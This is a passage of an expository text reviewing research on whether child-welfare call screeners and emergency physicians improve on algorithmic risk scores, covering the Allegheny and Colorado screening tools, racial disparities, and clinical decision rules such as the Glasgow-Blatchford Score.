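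The car loans suggest that a case can be difficult even when the person judging it has no extra information. The recruiters did have extra information from the interview, but it was brief and they were meeting strangers. The test predicted a difference of only 12 days between a green and a yellow applicant, so even a modestly informative interview should have justified some exceptions. But the recruiters seem to have given their impressions too much weight when making exceptions.

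Feedback probably helps, though none of these studies gave it to some people and withheld it from others. A supplier learns within weeks whether a customer has paid, while a recruiter may never hear that a new worker has left. But demand planners see sales figures regularly and still raised their forecasts too often. Feedback may do little for people who would rather believe good news, or whose colleagues in sales want a high forecast.

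Large departures from an algorithm don't help as reliably as the forecasting results suggest. Large adjustments worked better in forecasting, presumably because planners made them for definite reasons. In hiring, the largest departure was to choose a red applicant over a green one, and those exceptions turned out worse than choosing a yellow applicant. A larger departure increases both the possible gain and the possible loss, so a firm that lets staff make only large changes still needs to ask what information they are acting on.

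## What do call screeners in Allegheny County know that the risk score does not?

Workers on a child-maltreatment hotline get private information by speaking to the person making the report. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, an account by a researcher who sat beside one worker in July 2021, describes a report about a couple with a one-year-old son. A relative had phoned to say the house was filthy, both parents were using cocaine and they had left the boy unsupervised. Medical and criminal records showed past drug problems. But staff who visited found a clean house, a mother who had been sober for a year and a father who was working, though he said he had recently started using drugs again. The worker then ran a program that scores families from county records. It rated this family high-risk, and the worker decided to investigate.

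The risk score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. Several research groups have studied how workers use the tool, mostly with data from before 2020.

### From county records to a number

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate any report that alleges abuse as the state defines it. The tool matters for the other reports, most of which allege neglect. The county can investigate these (screen them in) or decline to (screen them out). A call screener gathers information, makes a recommendation, runs the tool and passes the report to a supervisor, who makes the final decision.

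*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version of the tool, which the county's contractors trained on reports from April 2010 to July 2014. One of its two models estimated the chance that someone would report the child again, and the other estimated the chance that the child would go into foster care. Both used records on everyone named in the report, including earlier reports, criminal history, public benefits and mental-health treatment.

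Each model scored each child from 1 to 20, with 5% of children at each score, and the screener saw only the highest of these scores. If one child scored 1 for a new report and 15 for foster care, and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the screen showed 15. A foster-care score of 18 or more for any child made the report a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a supervisor could still approve closing the report.

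The county replaced this version in late 2018. The new one dropped the model that predicted repeat reports, stopped using public benefits as an input and started using birth records. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a third version, in place since July 2019. If the score is above 17 and any child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a high-risk message instead of a number, and the default is to investigate unless a supervisor approves closing the report. If the score is low and the report involves no young children, a low-risk message recommends closing it, but screeners need no approval to ignore that message.

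On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's Department of Human Services (DHS) presents the tool as still in use and describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Allegheny County DHS (2024) defines the score more exactly as the estimated chance of safety problems so serious that a judge orders the child's removal from home within two years. Court-ordered removal is only a proxy for harm, because some children suffer harm but are not removed, and screeners say that others enter foster care because of family conflict rather than abuse.

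### What the screener hears and reads

Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the risk score uses only information that screeners can look up themselves, though they may not have time to read it all or know how to weigh it. A screener's private information therefore has to come from outside the records, chiefly from the call.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in 2021 and watched most of them work. The two supervisors they observed made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about one every six minutes. At that speed, a risk score that summarizes hundreds of recorded facts could help even someone who is allowed to read them all.

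Some of the reasons workers gave for overriding the score fit the definition of private information well. In one case, the score seemed to be high mainly because the inputs included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative, and the tool could not include the visit. Workers also asked why someone was calling. A string of reports might come from separated parents taking revenge on each other, or from a caller who had misunderstood another culture's way of raising children.

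Since 2018 the model has used the type of allegation, which screeners choose from broad categories such as "Caregiver Substance Abuse" and "Parent/Child Conflict". Workers asked for this change, which gives the model some information from the call, but the category leaves out what the caller said and how believable it was. A similar tool in a Colorado field experiment, *Better Together* (2025), could not use the text of the call either.

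Other overrides had little to do with private information. One worker dismissed a prison sentence from ten years earlier as irrelevant, giving a recorded fact less weight than the model did. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), which the GroupLens account summarises, describes a screener who wanted to close a report with a score of 20 because the young person was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. The score may have been right about the family's risk but still a poor guide to what the county should do.

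The feuding parents also show that the screeners and the tool had different goals. The first version of the tool partly predicted whether anyone would report the child again, and parents who keep reporting each other are quite likely to file another report. A high score would have accurately predicted something the screener had good reason not to care about. The county removed that target in 2018, but many workers thought foster care was a poor target too. They told Cheng and colleagues that they were judging whether a child was safe now, and asked callers whether there was food in the fridge and sheets on the beds.

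Workers also overrode the tool to correct faults they believed it had, and some of these beliefs were doubtful. One worker said that families on welfare scored higher than comparable families with private insurance. The model had stopped using public benefits more than two years before the interviews. The belief could still be partly true, since use of public mental-health services may raise a score, but the workers had few ways to check. The county told them little about the model so that they could not manipulate their entries to get the score they wanted. They improvised by betting on scores, or by running the tool with and without a relative to see what changed.

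Screeners also received almost no feedback on their decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that, apart from rare deaths and near-deaths, screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had screened in or out. A screener who routinely dismissed real warnings as family feuds would have had little chance to find out.

### The months when the score was wrong

The interviews show what workers say they use, but not whether it improves their decisions. A technical fault let researchers investigate this. Between August 2016 and the end of 2017, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool calculated certain scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and found that most were the same as, or close to, the ones workers had seen.

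The study covers 11,802 scored reports where the decision was up to the workers. Workers screened in 66% of the reports the tool showed as mandatory, but only 57% of those it showed as mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others.

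Investigations suggest that the workers were right to treat these reports differently. When workers screened in a report from the underestimated group, the agency opened a case for services more than half the time, compared with 15% for the other reports in the same range of displayed scores. The investigators who visit families do not see the score, so they were not following a corrected version of it.

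But this doesn't show that the workers learned anything from the call. Suppose a family has three earlier reports, but the query returns zero, so the tool shows a score of 12 instead of 18. A screener who opens the family's file will see all three reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access to the correct records a key reason for the good results. If that is right, the workers were using information the county already had on record, and the county could get the same benefit in every case by repairing the query, as it eventually did.

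The workers may not have noticed any errors. Before the tool existed, they screened in 58% of the reports that would have had a mandatory flag under the recalculated scores. A screener who kept working the old way and ignored the score would also have screened in more of the underestimated reports, because those families had more troubling histories. The workers didn't ignore the tool entirely, since their decisions followed the risk scores more closely after its introduction. But we can't tell from the comparison whether they spotted wrong scores or just paid limited attention to the scores.

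Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova report in a later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the fault did not distort scores at random. They could partly predict from a case's characteristics whether its score was distorted, so the affected families may have differed in risk from others with the same correct score.

They therefore compared underestimated reports with accurately scored ones that had the same correct score, adjusting for the worker, the time of year and the type of allegation. The odds that workers would screen in an underestimated report were about 1.7 times as high. Once screened in, these reports had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. The workers seem to have responded to a risk that even the correct score missed. This is better evidence that they knew something the score did not capture, though it might have been a detail of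 the family's history that the model weighed badly.

The evidence is much weaker for scores that were too high. Only 41 reports in the later analysis mistakenly had a mandatory flag. If the earlier figure of 57% comes from about that many reports, its margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points either way, and the difference from 66% could easily be due to chance. The 41 reports were screened in more often than reports with no flag, and they seemed less likely than similar cases to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues take this as a hint of automation bias, the habit of following a machine despite evidence against it, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

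Many of the workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, which may have helped them. By 2021, four of the nine call screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had never done the job without the tool. Newer workers might be less likely to catch a similar fault.

### A smaller racial gap, and why it is hard to interpret

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, with every child who scored 15 or more being investigated. The tool alone would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers, with the tool's help, screened in 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. The figures for the tool alone are hypothetical because the county has never used it without human decision-makers.

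The natural reading is that workers noticed when the tool was unfair to Black families and corrected it, and some workers said that they did consider bias in who gets reported. The counts in the paper suggest a less flattering explanation:

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone would investigate | 71% | 51% |
| Of these, workers screened out | 31% | 35% |
| Tool alone would not investigate | 29% | 49% |
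| Of these, workers screened in | 45% | 40% |

Given the same recommendation, workers were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child than a white one. Their overrides still narrowed the racial gap in investigation rates because they departed from the tool so often in both directions. More Black children had high scores, so more of them could have a report closed by an override, while more white children could have one opened. Deciding every report by coin toss would have eliminated the gap. The smaller gap is therefore not evidence that the overrides drew on private information, though it may be welcome for other reasons.

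Cheng and colleagues also measured accuracy against outcomes like those the tool was built to predict. They counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. By this standard the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%.

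In April 2022, county staff told the researchers that they should have used a different file and a different way of excluding families with open cases, and that the children's identification numbers contained errors. The county supplied new data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022). The racial gap was still smaller for the workers, at 7.1 points, than for the tool alone, at 17.9. But the accuracy result reversed, with the tool right for 48.4% of children and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer believe that their analyses can show which is more accurate.

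Even perfect data would not fully settle the question, because the decision affects the outcome, as it does in student advising. A child whose case nobody investigates is probably less likely to enter foster care and more likely to be the subject of another report.

The corrected figures also imply that the tool alone would have investigated about 59% of Black and white children combined, while the workers investigated about 47%, so they don't compare the two at the same level of strictness. Fogliato and colleagues avoid this problem by having the tool screen in as many reports as the workers did. The tool alone would then have screened in 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the rest, compared with 62% and 53% for the workers. The workers' gap is still smaller, at 9 points against 15. The gap between poorer and better-off neighbourhoods was also smaller, at 1 point for the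 workers against 11 for the tool alone.

### What screeners did before they had a score

The tool looks better when compared with screeners working without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues examined 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, all of a type where workers decide whether to investigate. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. After the county introduced the tool, the gap shrank by 3.3 points. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool for the county.

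Most of the change came from reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the default is to investigate. The gap in that group fell by 6 points, or about 65%, and the reduction lasted. The overall gap fell sharply in 2016 but later widened again. The racial gap also varied much less between screeners after the tool arrived, among the 29 who had handled at least 20 reports both before and after. This suggests that some of the earlier differences came from which screener took the call rather than from anything the caller said.

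A smaller gap could still be harmful if Black children had been at greater risk and the county had stopped protecting them. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore estimated the gap between Black and white children with the same chance of entering foster care if left at home. It fell from 8.8–10.4 points to 6.2–7.2 points. The share of reports that the county screened out and in which a child then entered foster care within six months also fell, from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports involving white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children.

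A drawback of the improvement was that the county investigated more of the highest-scoring families without removing a child within six months. Some of those families may have received useful help, but others may have gone through a distressing investigation without any benefit.

The study compares two periods, so any other change in how the county treated Black and white families in 2016 could distort its results. For removals, the researchers could adjust for this by using abuse reports as a comparison, because the county always investigates them and the tool therefore doesn't affect them. After that adjustment, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 percentage points, about half of its earlier size. The estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant by the usual standard.

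An outside evaluation of the later version is harder to interpret. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021 with about 31,000 reported before the county had any tool. The chance of investigation rose by about 2 percentage points, and nearly all of the increase was among children with the high-risk message. Removals within six months of an investigation fell by 2.7 points. But they also fell by 1.5 points after abuse reports, where the score played no part, so perhaps half of the decline had other causes. The county had changed several policies along with the tool, and the later period included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

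Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool reduced the racial gap, while Cheng and colleagues found that workers reduced the gap in the tool's recommendations. These findings are compatible because they start from different baselines. Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data include all three arrangements:

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
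|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The fall from 7.8 to 7.1 is much smaller than the one Rittenhouse and colleagues found, partly because they count reports instead of children, cover more years and adjust for other differences. In both comparisons, the figure is still lower for workers with the tool than for workers without it.

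Advice with a large racial gap could still make decisions more equal. Suppose the county receives reports about 1,000 Black and 1,000 white children, and that 600 of the Black children and 400 of the white children have high scores. Without the tool, screeners investigate 75% of the high-scoring Black children, 60% of the high-scoring white children and 25% of everyone else. In total, they investigate 550 Black and 390 white children, a gap of 16 percentage points. Investigating all the high-scoring children and no others would produce a gap of 20 points.

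Now suppose that a default to investigate leads screeners to treat high-scoring white children as they already treat high-scoring Black children, and changes nothing else. Screeners then investigate 550 Black and 450 white children, and the gap falls to 10 points. The default removes an inconsistency in how screeners treat children with similar scores, while their overrides keep the decisions from following the scores completely.

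## Does a risk score help child-welfare teams use their own information?

In Allegheny County, a high score makes investigation the default. *Better Together*, by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of workers could instead consult a similar score or ignore it. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Children whose teams could see the score went on to have fewer hospital visits associated with maltreatment. But those teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so they can't simply have been following the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped the teams make better use of their own information.

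### A summary of records the team already had

Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to review new reports and sent an investigator in about 30% of cases. As in Allegheny County, each child was scored from 1 to 20 on the chance of being removed from home within two years. That chance was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20.

The developers had trained the model on about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014. Most of its predictive power came from the household's past contact with child welfare, and it did not use the current allegation. Here too, workers could look up nearly everything the score was based on, and they also knew what the caller had just said.

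The trial covered 4,681 children. The researchers randomised households, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported the family again. When the score was available, teams wrote it in their notes at least 73% of the time.

The researchers measured harm using statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the report. Their harm index combined six measures: urgent visits, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, substance exposure, confirmed maltreatment and intentional injury.

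| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (21%) | 0.068 |
| Urgent visits per child | 0.543 | −0.069 (13%) | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | −0.9 points (60%) | 0.004 |

All six measures fell, but none was statistically significant on its own at the usual 5% level. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not the way they combined them. A simple count of separate visits gives a weaker result (p = 0.10). The fall in extreme harm has the strongest statistical support, but it was not registered in advance either. The trial is reasonable evidence of a benefit, but the size of that benefit is very uncertain.

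### The same number of investigations, but different children

The overall investigation rate did not change, and high-scoring children were about as likely to be investigated as low-scoring ones with or without the tool. Even if these rates stay the same, the tool can help a team choose which children to investigate. Suppose 100 children have high scores, 20 of them are in real danger, and the team investigates 30 with or without the tool. If it chooses no better than chance, it reaches 6 of the 20. If the score prompts it to think harder about each case, it might reach 12.

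The researchers looked for this pattern among the 3,266 children whose reports the teams initially screened out. Random assignment should make the children assessed with and without the score equally at risk at the start, and no investigator visited the screened-out children after that first report. If those screened out with the score came to less harm, the teams had probably picked safer children to leave alone. Their harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower than that of children screened out without the score, but the difference just misses statistical significance at the 5% level.

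Two other results are consistent with this. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found existing injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the teams could see the score, compared with 6% when the teams could not. Among children scoring 16 to 20, teams that could not see the score tended to investigate those with less hospital-recorded harm in the previous six months, but teams that could see it showed no such tendency. The teams could not look up medical histories, so they must have been responding to something related to those histories.

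Better selection can explain the whole benefit only if investigations are very effective. If the screened-out children in the group with the score were 0.06 standard deviations safer than those in the control group, the investigated children must have been at greater risk by about 0.14, because total risk was the same in both groups. Yet the averages imply that investigated children in the group with the score ended up with slightly less harm than those in the control group, so investigation would have had to prevent all of the extra harm they faced and a little more. That is possible, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

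Teams have sensible reasons not to investigate every high-scoring child. State law requires a suitable allegation for an investigation, however troubling the family's history. Within the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, and another visit to them might achieve little. Teams also have to decide which children an investigation would help, but the score only predicts which children will be removed from their homes.

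### What changed in the discussions

Grimon and Mills propose that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. The teams saw the score after hearing the full report but before discussing what to do, so it could have influenced the whole discussion.

The researchers looked for signs of this in the teams' notes. When teams had the score, the share of notes mentioning siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points, from 59%. The share containing words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose by 4.3 points, from 65%. A program that sorted the notes into 131 topics could also predict whether a team had the score, but only slightly better than chance.

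These changes are small, and the words are only an indirect measure of attention. A team that writes "prior" may be comparing the new allegation with the family's past, which would fit the theory, or just recording it. So the notes don't show that teams used more private information. The teams may instead have made better use of details in the records that a single number can't convey.

Nearly all of the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, whether the researchers identified them by expressions of uncertainty in the notes, discussions of at least 15 minutes or a recent hospital visit. A tool that freed up attention should help most in such cases. In 11% of cases assigned to the tool, the team tried to see the score but a fault prevented it, and those children did no better than the control group. This suggests that opening the tool alone was not enough. But seeing any number might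 have reminded teams to consider the family's history, and the trial can't separate that effect from the effect of the information in the score.

### Could the score have decided alone?

The trial had no group in which the score made the decision, because the law requires investigations of some allegations regardless of predicted risk. The researchers instead estimated what would have happened to the control group under such a rule:

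1. They ranked the children by score and assumed that the county would investigate the top 30%, the same share as the teams did.
2. Where the team and the ranking agreed, they used the child's actual harm index.
3. Where the team had investigated but the ranking would not, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without an investigation, and again used the actual figure.
4. Where the ranking would have investigated but the team had not, they subtracted an assumed benefit, R, from the child's harm index, y. The result could not go below H, the value for a child with no relevant hospital visits. The estimate for each such child was therefore max(y − R, H).
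5. They averaged the results for all the children and repeated the calculation with different values of R.

The third step strongly favors the algorithm. The teams' choices were nearly unrelated to the score, so choosing children by score would have left out roughly 21 of every 30 the teams investigated. The calculation assumes that none of those children would have been harmed as a result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the trial worked because investigations protect children.

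The floor in the fourth step puts the algorithm at a disadvantage, but it is justified because 57% of children in the trial had no hospital visit after the report. An investigation can't reduce their recorded harm any further.

For values of R below one standard deviation, which the researchers consider realistic, there was less harm when teams had the score than in the algorithm's best case. But the difference was well within the margin of error, and for larger values of R the two were about equal. The paper's abstract implies that the teams would have beaten the algorithm, but the estimate doesn't establish this, even though the assumptions make the teams' result more impressive.

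Requiring the county to investigate the highest-scoring cases might have helped teams that could not see the score, but it had much less room to improve the decisions of teams that could. Among children who scored 20 and whom teams screened out, average harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's mean when teams lacked the tool, and only 0.1 above when they had it.

The algorithm in these comparisons also lacked the text of the new report, the most important document in the case. The county kept the tool narrow, partly to remind workers that their own expertise mattered, and the text was not on the state servers that ran the model. The trial therefore doesn't show how a team would compare with a newer model that can use the written allegation.

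### Corrections to earlier drafts

Some of the trial's more striking early findings did not hold up. Halfway through the trial, *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making*, by Grimon and Mills, reported that workers were already sensitive to risk as the tool measured it. But in the final data, investigation rates in the control group hardly varied with the score.

A 2024 abstract in *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services*, an American Economic Association conference programme, reported a 32% fall in injury hospitalisations. The current figure is 21%. The abstract also reported that teams with the score investigated high-risk children less often and low-risk children more often. *Better Together* attributes a similar pattern in an earlier draft to 544 children whose reports went to an overflow group that did not use the tool. The pattern disappears when those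 children are excluded.

A software error had also made the trial's reduction in health gaps between demographic groups look highly significant. The corrected estimates still suggest smaller gaps, but the reduction is not statistically significant. Because of faults in the randomisation, the researchers left out another 238 children and adjusted for the number of siblings in some families. The main finding of less harm remains after these corrections, but many of the supporting results are so close to the usual cut-offs that small changes in the sample could change whether they are statistically significant.

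### Explaining the score away in Douglas County

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran a separate trial in Douglas County, Colorado, with a similar tool from the same developers. They randomised whether a team could see the score, then compared investigations, repeat reports, foster care and the time each decision took. *Better Together* describes the results as a small reduction in discussion time and some change in investigation rates. COVID-19 disruptions and the method of randomisation left the trial too small to detect effects on what later happened to children.

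The Douglas trial also produced an unusual record of what workers said when they saw a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings held soon after the tool was introduced. Teams discussed 207 reports and could see the score for some of them.

Workers readily accepted scores that matched the team's view, and the researchers saw nobody question one. When a low score followed a decision to close a report, one worker said it "makes sense". Workers paid little attention to scores in the middle of the range, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number for me".

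When a score differed from the team's judgment, workers usually looked for faults in the tool. They closed one report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the parents' past substance use. In another case, they thought the score was too high because it reflected allegations against a biological parent, while the child was staying overnight with a step-parent. They also suspected that the tool gave alcohol too much weight and could not account for two parents having been sober for two weeks.

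Some of these are good examples of private information. The tool did not use the current report, so its score could not reflect a new step-parent or a recent change in drinking. But the same limitation applied when the score matched the team's judgment, and nobody mentioned it then. Workers who consider a tool's missing context only when they disagree with its score will dismiss it too often, even if their criticisms are all true. Eiermann and colleagues did not compare the decisions with later outcomes, so we can't tell how many of the dismissals were right.

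Workers were also unsure what the tool included. They expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the Douglas model did not use criminal records. A worker who thinks the score already accounts for a conviction may give it too little weight, even though this is information the worker could add.

Only two decisions clearly changed because of a high score. In one, a team was about to close a report of physical abuse when it saw a score of 16, and a worker returned to cuts that nobody had been able to explain. In the other, a score of 20 made a worker uncomfortable about closing a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another open report. The team contacted the colleagues handling that report and suggested investigating the two together.

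### Do the two counties disagree?

The transcripts seem to show workers ignoring the score, while the larger trial suggests that the score protected children. But the two studies had similar results on the question where they are easiest to compare, which is whether scores were related to decisions to investigate. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship and took this as confirmation that scores rarely changed decisions. *Better Together* also found almost no relationship, but its results suggest that teams can choose different children to investigate without following the score more closely.

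The timing of the score may also matter. In Douglas County, teams were supposed to look at the score after reaching an initial view, when it could confirm or challenge that view, and people tend to defend a decision they have just made. In the larger trial, teams saw the score before their discussion, when it could direct their attention without anyone having to change their mind. The two reversals in Douglas County fit the attention theory quite well, since in both cases workers returned to concerns they already knew about after seeing the score. Neither study randomised the timing, so this explanation is untested.

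A small set of transcripts could also miss important effects. In the larger trial, the share of children with extreme harm fell by 0.9 percentage points. If teams saw a score for half of the 207 Douglas reports, and those reports involved as many children per report as in the larger trial, the scores covered about 170 children. The same fall among them would mean one or two fewer children with extreme harm. Teams would have to change more than one or two decisions to achieve that, but the transcripts could still contain only a handful of changed decisions.

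The evidence conflicts more clearly on whether people act on high scores. Eiermann and colleagues report that workers with the tool were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases in the full Douglas trial. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found a stronger response in a third randomised trial, which covered 4,752 reports about children in Northampton County. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Seeing the score led to more foster-care placements and services for children at the highest predicted risk, little change for the rest, and fewer later reports of maltreatment. Supervisors could have achieved this benefit largely by following the score, without using their private information any better.

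Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, teams could see the risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In data from 2020 to 2023, access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports but had no such effect on higher-risk ones. The effects were strongest in the first months and then faded.

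The larger Colorado trial can't rule out similar fading. Its benefits were about the same for children first reported in each of the first three quarters of the sample, but there was no sign of benefit in the last quarter. Those children had the least time to appear in hospital records before the study ended, which may fully explain the difference. But the same pattern would also appear if teams had begun to pay less attention to the score.

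## Do physicians depart from risk models because of what they see in the patient?

If private information improves decisions anywhere, medicine is a likely place, because a doctor can examine the patient, ask questions and order a test, while child-welfare teams usually decide from a caller's report and a file.

Alur and colleagues applied their swap test to 3,617 people who came to three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. An emergency doctor had to decide whether to admit each one. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which dates from 2000, can help with this decision. It runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts: pulse, systolic blood pressure, haemoglobin, blood urea nitrogen (a waste product), sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, liver disease or black stools, or has recently fainted. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely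 go home. The score does not account for blood-thinning drugs, which can make bleeding more severe and may be missing from the patient's records.

The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have a bad outcome. They defined a bad outcome as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of going home. About 42% of patients had at least one of these.

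| Who gets a hospital bed | Share of all patients admitted | Share of bad outcomes caught | Share of other patients sent home | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever the doctor chose | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Everyone scoring above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% | 53% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

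The last rule makes the most correct decisions, but it is the best rule only if sending home someone who is bleeding dangerously is no worse than wasting a bed. Compared with the more cautious rules, the doctors did about as well as the score would with a cut-off somewhere between 0 and 1. Their overall record doesn't suggest that they knew anything beyond what the score includes.

The swap test indicates that doctors use information missing from the model's inputs. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. The doctors had admitted the patient with the bad outcome in 42 of those 44 pairs, compared with about 22 expected from guessing (p < 0.001).

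That result probably makes the doctors look better than they are, because being admitted to hospital can itself make a procedure more likely. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on procedures, and that the researchers could see when discharged patients came back. These points reduce the problem but don't remove it.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, returned to the same patients to see how much the doctors' knowledge could improve predictions. Among people with the same score, admission decisions were related to outcomes at most values of the score. The researchers then sorted patients into seven groups. Simple decision trees, which ask up to three yes-or-no questions about the recorded inputs, could not usefully divide these groups any further. The doctors' decisions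 still carried information about outcomes within the groups. But adding those decisions to the forecasts for 724 new patients reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference well within the margin of error.

A hospital might gain more by consulting doctors only where their judgement helps most. One scheme in the paper leaves the decision to the doctor in one of the seven groups and automates the other 86% of decisions. It admits 54% of the patients who could have gone home, compared with 77% for the doctors, but it catches 97.4% of bad outcomes instead of 99.7%. For every 1,000 patients like these, that means about 136 fewer needless admissions and 10 more dangerous discharges. The scheme would not meet guidelines, which call for tools that catch at least 99% of bad outcomes. The researchers also compared 2,187 possible schemes, including this one, on the same 724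 patients, so it might do less well on new patients.

### A feeling that something is wrong

The bleeding study doesn't show what the doctors noticed. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) came closer to finding out in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*. In 2004 they asked family doctors and paediatricians in Flanders to record two judgements about each of 3,890 sick children. One was a clinical impression of whether the illness was serious, based on the child's history and an examination. The other was whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they weren't sure why.

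The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of these were later hospitalized with a serious infection. The doctors had had a gut feeling about two of the six and 44 of the other 3,363. Gut feelings were therefore 25.5 times as common among the children with a serious infection as among the rest (a likelihood ratio with a 95% confidence interval of 7.9 to 82).

About 0.2% of the children had a serious infection, compared with 4.3% (two of 46) of those whose physician had a gut feeling that something was wrong. By the break-even rule, acting on all 46 feelings would be worthwhile if missing a serious infection is more than 22 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would accept that ratio if a false alarm only means a second examination. Because the estimate depends on just two infections, the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

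The doctors' gut feelings partly reflected information that a nurse could record on a form. A parent's statement that this illness was different from earlier ones raised the odds of a gut feeling about 36-fold. Drowsiness, abnormal breathing, weight loss and convulsions also made one more likely. Together with the other recorded signs, these explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings. More experienced doctors reported fewer gut feelings, and theirs were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that with practice, doctors come to include the same signs in their ordinary assessment.

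Later research also suggests that much of the information in a gut feeling can be written down. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* covers children with respiratory infections. Clinicians' gut feeling predicted which children would be hospitalized, but not once the researchers accounted for wheezing and for skin drawing in around the ribs with each breath.

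Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 feverish children at an emergency department in Riga and found a likelihood ratio of only 3.1 for the doctor's gut feeling. In 21 of the 23 cases where a gut feeling was correct, the doctor had also noted a standard warning sign such as drowsiness or fast breathing. This ratio isn't directly comparable with the Flemish one, which covers only children whom the doctor had already judged not to be seriously ill and so measures what the feeling added to the examination. The Riga ratio covers every child in the study, more than a quarter of whom had a serious infection.

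### Who gets tested for a heart attack

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer examined 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. A doctor who suspects a blocked heart artery can order a stress test or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries and can open a blockage with a small tube called a stent. Both tests are expensive, and catheterisation carries some risk.

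The researchers trained a model to predict whether a test would lead to treatment. The model used patients' records from the previous two years and their main symptom on arrival, but not the doctor's notes, X-rays or electrocardiograms (ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity). The doctors never saw the predictions, so the study compares their choices with the model's but doesn't show how they would have responded to its advice.

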